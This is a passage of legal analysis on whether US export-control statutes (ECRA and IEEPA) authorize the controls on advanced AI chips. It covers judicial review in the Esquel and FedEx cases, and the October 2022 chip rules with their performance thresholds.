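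The last sentence is the most restrictive, allowing the President to use the act "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten preceding paragraphs. If every control had to serve every objective, almost none would be lawful. A control that the United States adopts alone, for instance, does little for cooperation with other governments. A court would more likely ask whether the system as a whole serves the objectives, or whether a control conflicts with any of them. Even on that reading, the government could not use the act for a purpose Congress did not list, such as raising money.

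Courts have had more freedom to interpret these phrases since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Moloney still expects courts to uphold broad national security judgments by BIS, but recommends that the agency cite the specific part of ECRA behind each Entity List decision and explain the facts. Doing so would also help the agency answer a major questions challenge by showing how its action fits a purpose Congress chose.

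### What Americans do abroad

The act deals separately with the activities of U.S. persons, meaning American citizens and permanent residents, American companies, and anyone in the United States. An engineer might repair a machine in a Chinese factory without exporting anything, so the government needs authority over the engineer's work to stop the repair.

That authority is much narrower. It covers activities "relating to specific" nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, certain chemical plants, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and "foreign military, security, or intelligence services". A commercial chip factory is not on the list, so the government would have to connect the engineer's work to a weapon or to one of these services.

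In 2018 the last entry covered only "foreign military intelligence services". In December 2022 Congress changed this to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services", so the entry now covers whole armies and police forces as well as intelligence services. The government can cite the change as proof that Congress wanted broader controls on what Americans do. A challenger can answer that Congress amended the list eleven weeks after BIS first restricted Americans' work at advanced Chinese chip factories, and still did not add those factories.

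Another provision requires U.S. persons to get a license for activities that may support the design, production, use or repair of the listed weapons and nuclear projects. It can apply even if BIS does not control the items involved, and BIS can tell individual people that they need a license. The provision widens the power over support work, but it still concerns weapons. Its wording and the military connection therefore strongly support requiring a license for help with a missile, but only weakly support requiring one for repairs at a commercial memory-chip plant.

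### Licenses, lists and the catch-all

ECRA is most specific about methods. The Commerce Secretary must keep a list of controlled items and require licenses, and may attach conditions to a license or revoke it. The act also provides for telling people "individually by specific notice" that they need a license, which gives "is informed" letters an explicit basis. These provisions widen the government's practical power and make it hard to argue that BIS invented its basic tools.

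The Entity List also has an explicit basis in the act, but with a narrower test. The Secretary must list foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security and foreign policy, under a paragraph of the policy statement that covers weapons, terrorism, dangerous military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure. That paragraph doesn't mention human rights, though other parts of the statement do, so a listing based only on human rights is easier to challenge than one based on missile work.

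Congress also required the Secretary to refuse a license if the export would do significant harm to the American defense industrial base, and barred fees for license applications. In August 2025 Congress amended the act to require an annual report on licensing for certain buyers and countries, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). This amendment is weak evidence that Congress approved any particular control. The government could argue that Congress was watching the system closely and chose not to cut it back, but lawmakers may also ask for a report because they do not trust what an agency is doing.

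ECRA's list of powers ends with a catch-all clause that lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter", unless another law forbids it. The clause widens the grant, but only for steps that help carry out the rest of the act. BIS could probably use it to require a new kind of shipping record for controlled chips, but it would be a poor basis for regulating an entire industry that the main grant does not reach. In the 2021 eviction case, the Supreme Court read a public health agency's general power in light of the modest measures listed beside it, such as inspection and fumigation. A court could read ECRA's catch-all in the same way.

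### New technologies

Congress expected future inventions to need controls. Title 50, § 4817 of the U.S. Code requires the President to run a continuing process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Officials must consider how the technology is developing abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread. The process must include "a notice and comment period" for the public.

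This provision widens what the government can control and weakens the argument that Congress was thinking only about the technologies of 2018. But it also imposes a more demanding process. A challenger could argue that BIS must use this process for any important new technology, because otherwise the agency could avoid public comment by relying on its general power to list items.

The government has a fairly good answer for chips. The provision governs "technology", which under ECRA includes information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A finished chip is a commodity, although its blueprint may be technology. Congress also excluded from the provision many technologies that other parts of the export control system already cover. It allowed interim controls, including individual notices, so BIS can sometimes act before a full rule is ready.

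### Duties to consult and to weigh the costs

The Commerce Secretary must consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments and other agencies when using the act's main powers. This requirement narrows the Secretary's authority only slightly, because the Secretary does not have to follow the agencies' advice. It helps answer the objection that Commerce officials lack military expertise, since the act brings the Defense Department into the decision.

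The economic duties are more substantive. The government may impose controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy". It must also keep evaluating how the controls affect American technological leadership and use the results to avoid harming it. Congress also warned that unilateral U.S. controls are generally less effective on items widely available from foreign suppliers.

A challenger could use these duties against a rule that BIS issued without studying lost sales or foreign competitors, though ECRA's limits on court review would make such a claim difficult to bring. The duties also help the government, because they show that Congress expected export controls to have serious economic effects and still authorized them. A large cost to American chipmakers is therefore not, on its own, good evidence that BIS has claimed a power Congress never considered.

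### ECRA and IEEPA compared

| | IEEPA | ECRA |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A declared emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat, mainly from abroad | No emergency, but controls must serve the act's policy aims |
| Subject | Financial transactions, and dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest | Exports and transfers of commodities, software and technology, plus a short list of U.S. persons' activities |
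| Remedy | Investigating, blocking, regulating, compelling, voiding or prohibiting transactions | Lists, license requirements, conditions and outright prohibitions |
| Exceptions | Personal communications, humanitarian donations, informational materials and travel | The same exceptions, where they protect exports of items |
| Duration | Yearly renewal of the emergency, with reports to Congress every six months | Permanent |

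IEEPA is harder to invoke than ECRA because it requires an emergency, but it gives the President broader powers, including the power to freeze bank accounts and cancel contracts. ECRA mainly covers items that cross borders or change hands abroad. It is the better statute for a permanent licensing system because the government does not have to describe a long-term military rivalry as a new emergency each year.

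The government may not use ECRA to prohibit exports of items that IEEPA's exceptions protect, including informational materials. ECRA's provision on emerging technologies contains a similar ban. If an AI model counts as informational material, a challenger can therefore object to a control on it under either statute. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026), an essay about a control on AI models, instead treats the protection of informational materials as a limit on IEEPA that the EAR do not share.

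IEEPA still defines the carve-out from that protection by referring to two sections of the 1979 act, which were at issue in the encryption cases and which Congress repealed in 2018. The government could argue that the reference preserves the carve-out as Congress originally understood it. A challenger could argue that exports can no longer be "otherwise controlled" under sections that do not exist, which would mean the repeal left informational materials with more protection than they had in the 1990s.

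### TikTok and outbound investment

In 2020 President Donald Trump used IEEPA to try to ban TikTok, a video app with a Chinese parent company, saying China could use it to collect Americans' data and spread propaganda. The government argued that it was regulating business transactions, not the videos. Federal courts blocked the ban because IEEPA bars the President from restricting informational materials even "indirectly". In 2024 Congress passed a statute that named TikTok and required its Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

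Del Terzo presents this as an example of the Constitution working properly, with courts rejecting a broad executive claim and Congress responding with a specific law. The example has limits for chip controls because Trump lost in court in 2020 over an express exception, not because IEEPA's general wording was too vague, and chips have no comparable exception. The Supreme Court's later ruling concerned free speech. The example does show that claims about national security do not override an exception Congress wrote into the statute.

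The dispute over American investment in China is closer to chip controls. In August 2023 President Joe Biden declared an emergency over advances by "countries of concern" in technologies with military and intelligence uses. In Executive Order 14105, he directed the Treasury Department to restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technologies and some AI systems. The investments mattered because they could bring those companies expertise and contacts as well as money.

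Del Terzo considers this use of IEEPA especially exposed to a major questions challenge because it regulated what Americans did with their own capital, and he sees no independent presidential power over such investments. He also calls it unprecedented, which is somewhat too strong, since Clinton had used IEEPA to ban new American investment in Iran and Biden had done the same for Russia in 2022. The order was new in placing a lasting restriction on selected industries in a country with which the United States otherwise traded freely. The government could have answered a challenge by arguing that the Chinese companies were foreign property and that the order focused on technologies with military uses.

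In December 2025, before a court had decided the question, Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act as part of the annual defense bill. The act authorizes the Treasury to ban some investments and require notice of others in named fields, including advanced chips and AI, in China and several other countries. The Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to write the rules. The act makes a major questions challenge to those rules much weaker because its text specifies the countries, the technologies and the type of restriction.

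It does not prove that the 2023 order was unlawful. Legislators may pass a specific law because the old one was inadequate, which a challenger would emphasize, or because they want to support a policy and make it last, which the government would emphasize. The same ambiguity affects the 17 years of export controls under IEEPA.

### Could IEEPA replace ECRA in court?

If a court held that ECRA did not cover a particular chip control, the President could try to restore it under IEEPA. Under *Title 50, § 4825* of the U.S. Code, ECRA generally does not "modify, repeal, supersede, or otherwise affect" other laws that authorize export controls. Parts of the EAR still cite IEEPA as well as ECRA. Presidents kept renewing the 2001 emergency after ECRA passed, in part because Congress had left three sections of the 1979 act in place.

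The government might still need a new order. IEEPA requires a new emergency declaration for any new threat, and the 2001 declaration concerned the loss of export controls in general. Biden's 2023 declaration, about chips and AI that strengthen foreign militaries, is a closer match. An order that explained how a particular class of chips contributed to that threat would be safer than one that only cited either emergency.

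Whether the government could rely on IEEPA instead would also depend on why the court found that ECRA did not authorize the control. If the problem was that the control concerned something other than an item, such as a financial transaction with a Chinese chip company, IEEPA could provide the authority because it covers dealings in foreign property. But if the court thought the control was too large for Congress to have authorized in general terms, the government would have to explain why a vaguer statute authorized it.

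The government would have two good arguments. IEEPA expressly lets the President prohibit "exportation", and Presidents have long used the statute for embargoes that stop most trade with a country. A ban on chip exports is therefore much closer to the statute's traditional use than a tariff is. The challenger's best reply would be that Congress replaced emergency export controls with ECRA, which has its own limits, and that a President should not escape those limits by declaring an emergency. The steel companies made a similar argument in 1952, after Truman seized their mills instead of following the procedures Congress had provided. But Congress had not preserved a separate seizure power for Truman, whereas ECRA expressly leaves other export control laws intact.

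No court has decided whether IEEPA can authorize a control that ECRA does not. The government would probably have the better argument if the control covered physical chips and the military threat was well documented. Relying on IEEPA would not help the government control software or AI models that count as informational materials, because the same exception applies under both statutes.

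## The Esquel case: what courts will review and who can sue

In July 2021 a Chinese textile company sued to get off the Entity List. It had a respectable argument about the wording of ECRA and almost no military connections. It lost mainly because Congress has barred the usual kind of lawsuit against a federal agency in export control cases, and the kind that remains is much harder for challengers to win. A chip company raising the major questions doctrine would face the same problem.

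### A spinning mill in Xinjiang

Changji Esquel Textile runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, where the U.S. government has found that China imprisons Uyghurs and other minorities and forces them to work. In July 2020 the Commerce Department added Changji and ten other Chinese companies to the Entity List. It cited forced labor as its reason for listing Changji, which denied the accusation.

Esquel's argument began with the wording of ECRA's Entity List provision, which refers to a policy paragraph on weapons, terrorism and similar threats. But human rights appear only in a separate paragraph, which calls for controls that carry out American foreign policy, "including the protection of human rights".

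Changji argued that Congress, by tying the list to weapons and terrorism, had ruled out listing a company for anything else. It relied on the familiar rules of interpretation that naming some grounds excludes others, that a specific provision prevails over a general one, and that courts should not read one clause so broadly that another becomes pointless. It also cited a bill that would have added serious human rights abuses to the paragraph on weapons and terrorism. Both houses of Congress had passed the bill, in different forms. Changji argued that the bill would change nothing if the Secretary could already list companies for those abuses.

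In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel accepted the government's best argument, that ECRA's catch-all clause for other necessary actions covered the listing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that listing human-rights violators "falls comfortably within" the clause, because the act names human rights among the purposes of export controls. The Entity List provision required the Secretary to list some threats but did not forbid her to list others. Changji's lawyers had conceded at the hearing that she could probably keep a separate list of human-rights abusers, which left little to dispute beyond which list the company belonged on.

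The court thus accepted foreign policy as a sufficient ground for a control. The department did not have to show that selling American goods to the mill would help a foreign army. But Congress had named human rights in the statute, so the ruling leaves open whether "foreign policy" also covers aims that Congress did not mention, such as winning a concession in trade talks.

In March 2023 BIS wrote human rights into its criteria for the list and cited the ruling in support, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Amends EAR to Explicitly Include Protection of Human Rights* (2023). This matters for AI as well as textiles, because SenseTime and Megvii, which make facial recognition software, were among the first companies the Commerce Department listed over human rights, in October 2019.

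### What survives of judicial review

People usually sue federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law that makes agencies take public comments on most new rules. It also lets courts overturn decisions that are arbitrary, unsupported by evidence or beyond an agency's powers. Congress exempted the "functions exercised" under ECRA from almost all of these provisions, with exceptions for some penalty proceedings.

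Congress included the exemption deliberately. The 1979 export act had a similar one, and Cordell (1991), in *Judicial Review under the Export Administration Act of 1979*, describes an attempt to remove it. In June 1990 the House passed a bill that would have let exporters challenge nearly everything except the decision to put a product on the control list. President George H. W. Bush's administration opposed this change, and Bush vetoed the export bill that Congress eventually passed. Congress kept the exemption in 2018.

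A company can still argue that a control violates the Constitution, for example by restricting free speech. It can also ask for ultra vires review, in which a court decides only whether an official plainly exceeded a clear statutory limit. The leading case is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), in which the federal labor board put professional employees in a bargaining unit with other workers without letting the professionals vote on it. The statute expressly forbade this, and the Supreme Court allowed the challenge even though the statute did not provide for review.

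The D.C. Circuit hears such a claim only if Congress has not expressly barred all judicial review and the challenger has no other way to raise the claim. The challenger must then show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". Under ECRA, the last requirement is usually the hardest to meet.

FedEx, the delivery company, argued that courts should apply a less strict test because Congress had withdrawn only APA review. BIS had penalized FedEx for carrying shipments that broke the export rules, and FedEx objected that the agency was holding it liable whether or not it knew about the violations. The D.C. Circuit refused to relax the test in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), eleven days before the Esquel ruling. The judges held that an ordinary legal mistake was not enough; the agency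 had to have openly crossed a "congressionally drawn line in the sand". They added that courts owe the executive extra deference when a statute concerns national security and foreign policy.

Changji could not meet that test. Katsas wrote that rules of interpretation can settle close questions, but he would not use them to find a clear prohibition in a provision that did not mention human rights. The court also declined to examine the evidence of forced labor, because doing so would have restored much of the review Congress had taken away.

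At least one exporter has won on these terms. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), as Cordell recounts, an administrative judge cleared Dart of exporting machinery to Czechoslovakia without a license, but a senior Commerce official reversed the decision, fined him $150,000 and barred him from exporting for 15 years. The D.C. Circuit held that the official could not reverse the judge's decision, because the 1979 act only let the official "affirm, modify, or vacate" it. Such a win has limited value, because the court only sends the case back, and the agency may reach the same result by the proper procedure.

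The Supreme Court has since endorsed the narrow approach. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), Texas and a local business argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no power to license a private site for nuclear waste. The Court held that they could not sue, partly because they had presented "a typical statutory-authority argument" as an ultra vires claim. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses* reports that the Court also called such claims a "Hail Mary pass" (a desperate long throw in American football), quoting a 2009 opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge.

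### Clear authorization or clear prohibition?

Under the major questions doctrine, the government must show that Congress clearly authorized its action, whereas in ultra vires review the challenger must show that Congress clearly prohibited it. Many controls will be neither clearly authorized nor clearly prohibited.

Suppose BIS used the catch-all clause to require a license before any American firm could give accounting advice to a Chinese company. ECRA does not clearly authorize such a rule, because accounting advice is not an "item", but no provision expressly forbids it either. The rule would fail if the government had to show clear authorization, but it would survive if the challenger had to show an express prohibition, however large the rule's effect on the economy.

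The same facts can also count differently depending on which test the court applies. In the Esquel case, the court gave no weight to the pending bill on human rights, because a bill that has not passed cannot create a clear prohibition. In a major questions case, a measure that Congress has considered and not enacted counts against the government. So does using a power in a new way, and the Commerce Department had never listed anyone over human rights before ECRA passed, although it had said since 2012 that it could. The court did not mention the doctrine, which the Supreme Court had named less than three weeks earlier, and the listing of one textile mill was very unlikely to qualify as a major question.

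No court has decided which burden governs a major questions challenge under ECRA. The government would argue that Congress decided this when it withdrew APA review. It would say that the doctrine is a way of reading statutes, and that a challenger who can point only to a lack of authorization is making the kind of argument the Supreme Court rejected in the nuclear waste case. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Barrett joined that opinion, and they were also two of the three justices who applied the major questions doctrine to tariffs. Barrett's version of the doctrine fits the government's position especially well because she regards it as part of ordinary interpretation.

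The government could add that Congress limits judicial review where it expects the President to use his own constitutional powers. Del Terzo suggests something similar about foreign investment, where Congress barred courts from reviewing the President's decisions to block deals on security grounds. He thinks this may show that Congress saw the subject as close to the core of Article II. The argument is weaker for ECRA, which covers many civilian sales.

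*Loper Bright*, which ended judicial deference to agencies, may not help a challenger much either. The Supreme Court based that decision largely on the sections of the APA that instruct judges, and ECRA exempts BIS from those sections.

A challenger would start from Justice Gorsuch's view that the doctrine protects the Constitution's grant of lawmaking power to Congress. The challenger would then argue that if Congress never gave BIS the power to issue the rule, the rule is an attempt by the executive to make law. This would be framed as a constitutional claim because constitutional claims survive ECRA's exemption. But a court could reject this argument under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that exceeding a statute does not by itself violate the Constitution, since otherwise every dispute about an agency's powers would become a constitutional case.

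A challenger could also argue that the exemption covers only functions exercised "under" the act, so a control ECRA does not authorize is subject to ordinary APA review, and the government must show its authority. FedEx made this argument in one sentence of a footnote. The D.C. Circuit replied that the argument merely repackaged the ultra vires claim, and that FedEx had forfeited it by raising it so briefly. A company that argued the point fully would still have to overcome the first objection.

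The challenger could also rely on a prohibition in ECRA itself. The act's policy statement includes a requirement that controls be necessary, but Congress left that judgment to the executive, so few violations would be clear. A control meant solely to raise money would be easier to challenge, and Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the act's ban on license fees is specific enough to meet the ultra vires test.

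In the tariff case, the justices asked whether IEEPA authorized tariffs and did not require the importers to find a clause forbidding them. This is the challenger's best recent example, but IEEPA has no exemption from APA review like ECRA's. Cordell describes a 1984 case, *Nuclear Pacific v. Department of Commerce*, from one of the periods when the export regulations depended on IEEPA. A maker of radiation-shielding windows could not get a license to supply nuclear plants in India, and a federal judge let it challenge the denial under the APA. If ECRA did not cover a chip control and the government defended it under IEEPA instead, the government could therefore lose its protection from ordinary review.

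A company bringing a civil suit under ECRA would probably have to meet the ultra vires burden, at least in Washington, where the FedEx and Esquel rulings bind trial judges. If so, the government would win most cases where the statute is silent. A court might be more willing to treat one of ECRA's limits as a clear prohibition if the control were enormous, but that is a guess about how judges behave, and the existing cases do not support it.

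### Why a criminal defendant may be better placed

Ognian Bozarov, a Bulgarian trade official, arranged to buy equipment for making computer discs from a Dutch company, which got it from an American supplier. The equipment left in 1982 and 1983 without the required export license. The authorities arrested Bozarov in San Francisco in December 1990, when he arrived to host a trade delegation. He argued that the 1979 export act violated the nondelegation doctrine because Congress had given the Commerce Secretary lawmaking power and stopped courts from reviewing how the Secretary used it. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the indictment.

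The 9th Circuit reversed in *United States v. Bozarov* (1992). Bozarov argued that Congress must give an agency an intelligible principle so that courts can check whether the agency followed it. The government argued that the principle is meant to guide the agency and let Congress check its compliance, and the judges preferred that view. The judges also thought foreign policy called for broad delegations, because Congress could not revise a list of controlled goods quickly enough and courts in different regions might disagree about what exporters could ship.

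But the judges took some comfort that courts could still hear constitutional claims and claims that the Secretary had exceeded his authority, such as by controlling exports for a purpose outside the act. They did not explicitly say that the challenger must also find a specific prohibition. This could make California, where Nvidia and AMD have their headquarters, a somewhat better place to sue than Washington, though California judges would now also have to follow the 2025 nuclear waste ruling.

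Bozarov lost, but the 9th Circuit did consider his argument. It rejected prosecutors' objections that he should have gone through the Commerce Department's procedures first and that he could not challenge the whole act. A ruling against the act would have prevented his conviction, and a defendant may insist that the court judge him under a valid law.

A defendant also does not need a statute that lets him sue, because the government brought the case. He might therefore avoid the ultra vires test. The D.C. Circuit justifies that test partly because the challenger is asking a judge to intervene where Congress has not provided for review, and a defendant resisting a prison sentence is not making that request. A person charged with breaking a chip rule could therefore argue that he committed no crime unless Congress had clearly authorized the rule. No court has ruled on this under ECRA, and prosecutors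 would answer that a defendant should not get a more searching review than a law-abiding company.

His advantage is limited to questions of law. Under the Ninth Circuit's cases, the decision to control a product is not an element of the crime, so a defendant cannot avoid conviction by showing that officials had no good reason to restrict it. Yi-Chi Shih, an engineering professor convicted of exporting specialized chips to China, argued on appeal that national security controls should not have applied to the chips, which would have lowered the starting point for his sentence. The court rejected the claim, according to Export Compliance Daily's *9th Circuit Rejects Claim That Circuits Shouldn't Have Been Subject to Nat'l* (2024).

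Narrower arguments about a statute's text have done better than attacks on delegation. In the case summarized in Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Kuok* (2012), the Ninth Circuit rejected the defendant's argument that the Arms Export Control Act delegated too much power, but agreed with him that attempting to cause an arms export was not a federal crime.

Few companies would want to test a rule by deliberately breaking it, because executives could go to prison and the company could lose its export privileges. The defendants who do reach an appeals court are often people who hid what they were doing.

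### Why exporters seldom sue and importers did

To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court could remedy. An American exporter that loses a sale because of a control can usually show this. Lawsuits are scarce more because of incentives than because of standing.

A chipmaker that sues BIS over one product will probably need the agency's permission to sell the next one. Officials have wide discretion over licenses, and an exporter would find it hard to prove that they had retaliated against it for suing. Lawsuits are also slow. Changji's unsuccessful request for a temporary order took about a year, and a chip can lose much of its value in that time. Companies can act faster by designing a weaker product, as Nvidia did with the H20, or by lobbying the White House. The government eased its H200 policy without a court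 order.

Settlements keep other disputes away from judges. FedEx settled two cases, for $370,000 and $500,000, and each time gave up its right to challenge the settlement in court. It did not sue over the underlying rule until about a year after the second payment. As a carrier, FedEx depended less on export licenses than a chipmaker does.

Changji had less to lose by suing because it was already on the list. Even so, its parent company negotiated with the Commerce Department while the suit was pending, but the talks failed, according to Just Style's *Esquel workers globally pay price for US shoddy enforcement action*. Suits remain uncommon, though an order on AI models led to one in 2026, and Dong identifies many parties that could sue over the payments the government has demanded for chip licenses.

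The importers who challenged the IEEPA tariffs had to pay as their goods arrived, so they could calculate their exact losses and hope for a refund. An exporter that won a similar case might regain the right to sell its chips, but it would probably not recover the sales it lost while the control was in force. Unlike chip exporters, the importers did not need a license from the officials they were suing, and the tariffs fell on so many businesses that small companies with no other dealings with the government could bring the case. The importers also had a court set up for such disputes, the Court of International Trade. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the suits belonged there and upheld that court's ruling against the tariffs.

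## The October 2022 chip controls

On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted China's access to advanced chips, the machines that make them, and American help in running those machines. ECRA's wording fits most of the rule well. The legal basis for restricting American help is much weaker, because Congress listed the activities of U.S. persons that the government may control, and making chips is not on the list. No court has ruled on a major questions challenge to any part of the rule.

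The rule grew out of private notices. At the end of August 2022, the government told Nvidia and AMD that it was restricting sales of their high-end AI chips to China, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls*, a 2023 article in the *American Journal of International Law*. In October, BIS extended the restriction to the whole industry and added controls covering chipmaking machines, factories and engineers.

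### How BIS measures a chip

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula counts it as two. These operations make up most of the arithmetic in training an AI model. The bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number. Chips process numbers with fewer bits faster but less precisely, and the formula multiplies by the bit length to adjust for this tradeoff.

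Nvidia's H200 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The main control threshold is 4,800, less than a third of the H200's TPP.

The 2022 rule used nearly the same calculation and the same figure of 4,800, but it covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon produced versions for China with slower connections. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in October, simplified the entry for chips by dropping the connection test. It also began to control some less powerful chips with high performance per square millimeter. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,370 kept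 it just outside the new limits. BIS corrected some details in April 2024, and that December it added controls on the fast memory that AI chips need and on more kinds of chipmaking equipment.

### Chips, machines and factories

The control on chips has the best statutory support. A chip is plainly an "item" under ECRA, and BIS added chips to its control list, which is the act's ordinary method. BIS also explained why it thought the chips would contribute to China's military potential. A challenger could dispute which chips BIS chose to control, but would struggle to argue that ECRA gave it no authority to control chips.

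Chipmaking machines are also items, so the statutory wording fits them equally well. Their military link is less direct, because only some of the chips they make end up in weapons or military computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first gave the most advanced machines a new entry on its control list. In 2023 it moved them into existing entries and added more types, as its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) explains.

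The best textual objection to the equipment control is procedural. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the "urgent need" to counter China's actions and acknowledged that it was not using ECRA's process for emerging technologies, which would have required public comment first. A challenger could call this an admission that BIS had skipped a step Congress required. The government would answer that BIS had used its general power to list items, which does not depend on that process. BIS invited comments afterward and answered 43 of them in the 2023 revisions.

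The rule also created two end-use controls. One covers certain items for a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. The other control covers any item subject to the EAR, even an ordinary pump or bolt, if the exporter knows it will help make chips at an advanced Chinese factory.

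ECRA lets the Secretary list end uses that threaten national security because they involve weapons or dangerous military programs. This fits supercomputers well, since BIS had evidence that China used some of them in nuclear weapons work. It fits chip factories only moderately well, because an advanced factory may mainly supply phones and data centers. If a court doubted that making chips was a threatening end use, the government could still rely on its general power over items, which covers equipment such as pumps but not the repairs an engineer carries out.

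### American engineers in Chinese factories

Some of the machines in Chinese chip factories come from the Netherlands or Japan, and the EAR do not cover all of them. BIS tried to close this gap by controlling what U.S. persons do with such equipment. Since October 12, 2022, they have needed a license to ship, help ship or service it if they know that it will help make chips at an advanced factory in China.

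BIS defined an advanced factory as one that makes processors with features of 16 or 14 nanometers or less, flash memory with at least 128 layers, or working memory at 18 nanometers or less. For some equipment and materials, a U.S. person who did not know whether a factory met these criteria still needed a license. For the most advanced machines, the 2022 rule required a license "regardless of end use or end user".

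BIS announced that work at advanced chip factories "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. The statute is much narrower, since Section 4812 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code lists only "specific" weapons, projects and foreign services. BIS relied on § 4813, which covers activities that "may support" the listed weapons. That section lets the Secretary announce, by amending a regulation, that Americans need a license for an activity that "involves" such support.

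BIS reasoned that an engineer who services a factory's machines helps it make advanced chips, that such chips can run simulations of nuclear explosions and missiles, and that China's weapons programs could obtain them. Each step is plausible, but BIS required a license even when the engineer could not determine the precise end use. Before 2022 the controls on U.S. persons had generally applied only to people who knew they were contributing to a prohibited use.

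A challenger has several good arguments against this reading. The word "specific" suggests that Congress had identifiable weapons or programs in mind. The statute requires that an activity involve support that may help a weapon, but BIS acted because an activity could involve such support, which adds a second layer of uncertainty. The theory also has no obvious limit, because a missile program needs steel and electricity too. If contributions that remote are enough, BIS could require a license for almost any work that Americans do for Chinese industry.

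The government's best answer begins with the phrase "may support", which is loose for a statute about nuclear weapons and suggests that Congress did not expect proof in each case. ECRA's policy statement also calls for controls on "specific activities of United States persons" for purposes that include preserving American military superiority. The government could add that, without this control, a Chinese factory that lost its American machines could get around the other controls by buying foreign machines and hiring American engineers to run them.

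These are sensible reasons for Congress to authorize the control, but they do not show that it did. The policy statement explains why the government should control Americans' activities, while § 4812 lists the activities it covers. At best, the statute gives fair support to a license requirement for work at a factory with known links to a weapons program. It gives weak support to a requirement covering every advanced factory in China, and very little to one covering the most advanced machines regardless of what the factory makes.

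The December 2022 amendment, which added foreign military and security services to the list in § 4812, does not fix the legal problem with the rule as BIS wrote it. BIS relied on its power to announce license requirements, and Congress left that power limited to weapons and nuclear projects. To use the amendment, BIS would have to issue a new rule and link each factory, or at least the industry, to China's armed forces or police.

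In 2023, one commenter pointed out that no American ally had told its citizens that helping China make advanced chips could in itself support weapons of mass destruction. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised the control in response so that it would not unduly prevent Americans from working for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries. The revision made the control less disruptive but did not make chipmaking any more similar to the activities listed in the statute.

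The control on engineers' work is probably too small to be a major question by itself. BIS expected the main provision to produce only five more license applications a year, though a presumption of denial discourages people from applying. But a court would not need the doctrine to reject the control, because a challenger could argue, as in the student loan case, that it fails on an ordinary reading of the statute.

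The outcome of a challenge to the October 2022 rule would depend largely on who brought it. An equipment company suing BIS in Washington would have to point to a clear prohibition, and the Esquel ruling suggests that a list of permitted controls does not clearly forbid others. An engineer facing prosecution could argue more simply that Congress never made the work a crime, and probably has the best case of anyone the rule affects.

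### The military evidence and the civilian trade

BIS gave fairly detailed military reasons for the rule. It found that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military planning and logistics, and improve autonomous systems for radar, jamming and intercepting signals. It also cited China's use of AI to monitor its citizens, which matters legally because ECRA's stated purposes include human rights.

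The most concrete evidence concerned two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. China's National University of Defense Technology had built them with American processors, and the U.S. government believed that China used both in nuclear explosive activities. In the same rule, BIS tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations, including seven national supercomputing centers and several companies better known for AI software, such as SenseTime and iFlytek.

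To justify controls on other buyers in China, BIS relied on what it calls China's policy of military-civil fusion. BIS said that under this policy the Chinese government removes barriers between civilian companies and the defense industry, and can demand information and help from companies. A chip that a private company buys for a search engine could therefore end up serving the army, and the American exporter would be unlikely to find out. If a court accepts this argument, BIS has a reason to control sales to civilian buyers; otherwise, the evidence about supercomputers supports only a much narrower rule.

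The rule covers a great deal of civilian trade. BIS wrote that chipmaking equipment held "great commercial promise" in communications, health care and transportation. The chips that train military AI also run shopping sites and translate text. The 2023 threshold covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sells to gamers. However, BIS created an exception for some chips not meant for data centers, provided exporters notify it first. BIS did not estimate what share of the affected trade was civilian.

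But it is often hard to tell which buyers are civilian. Khawam (2026) notes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that Tencent, which runs China's most popular messaging app, is also listed by the U.S. Defense Department as a "Chinese Military Company". Being listed does not prove that a company's chips serve the army, but it shows why the government would resist a test that classified every sale as either civilian or military.

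### Are the controls a major question?

The economic stakes have grown since 2022. In August 2022, Nvidia told investors that the government's notice put about $400 million of sales at risk in the next quarter. Lam Research, which makes chipmaking equipment, expected the October rule to cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023. In May 2025, Nvidia forecast that it would lose about $8 billion in one quarter from the restriction on the H20 alone. Khawam estimates the Chinese market for future generations of advanced chips at tens of billions of dollars.

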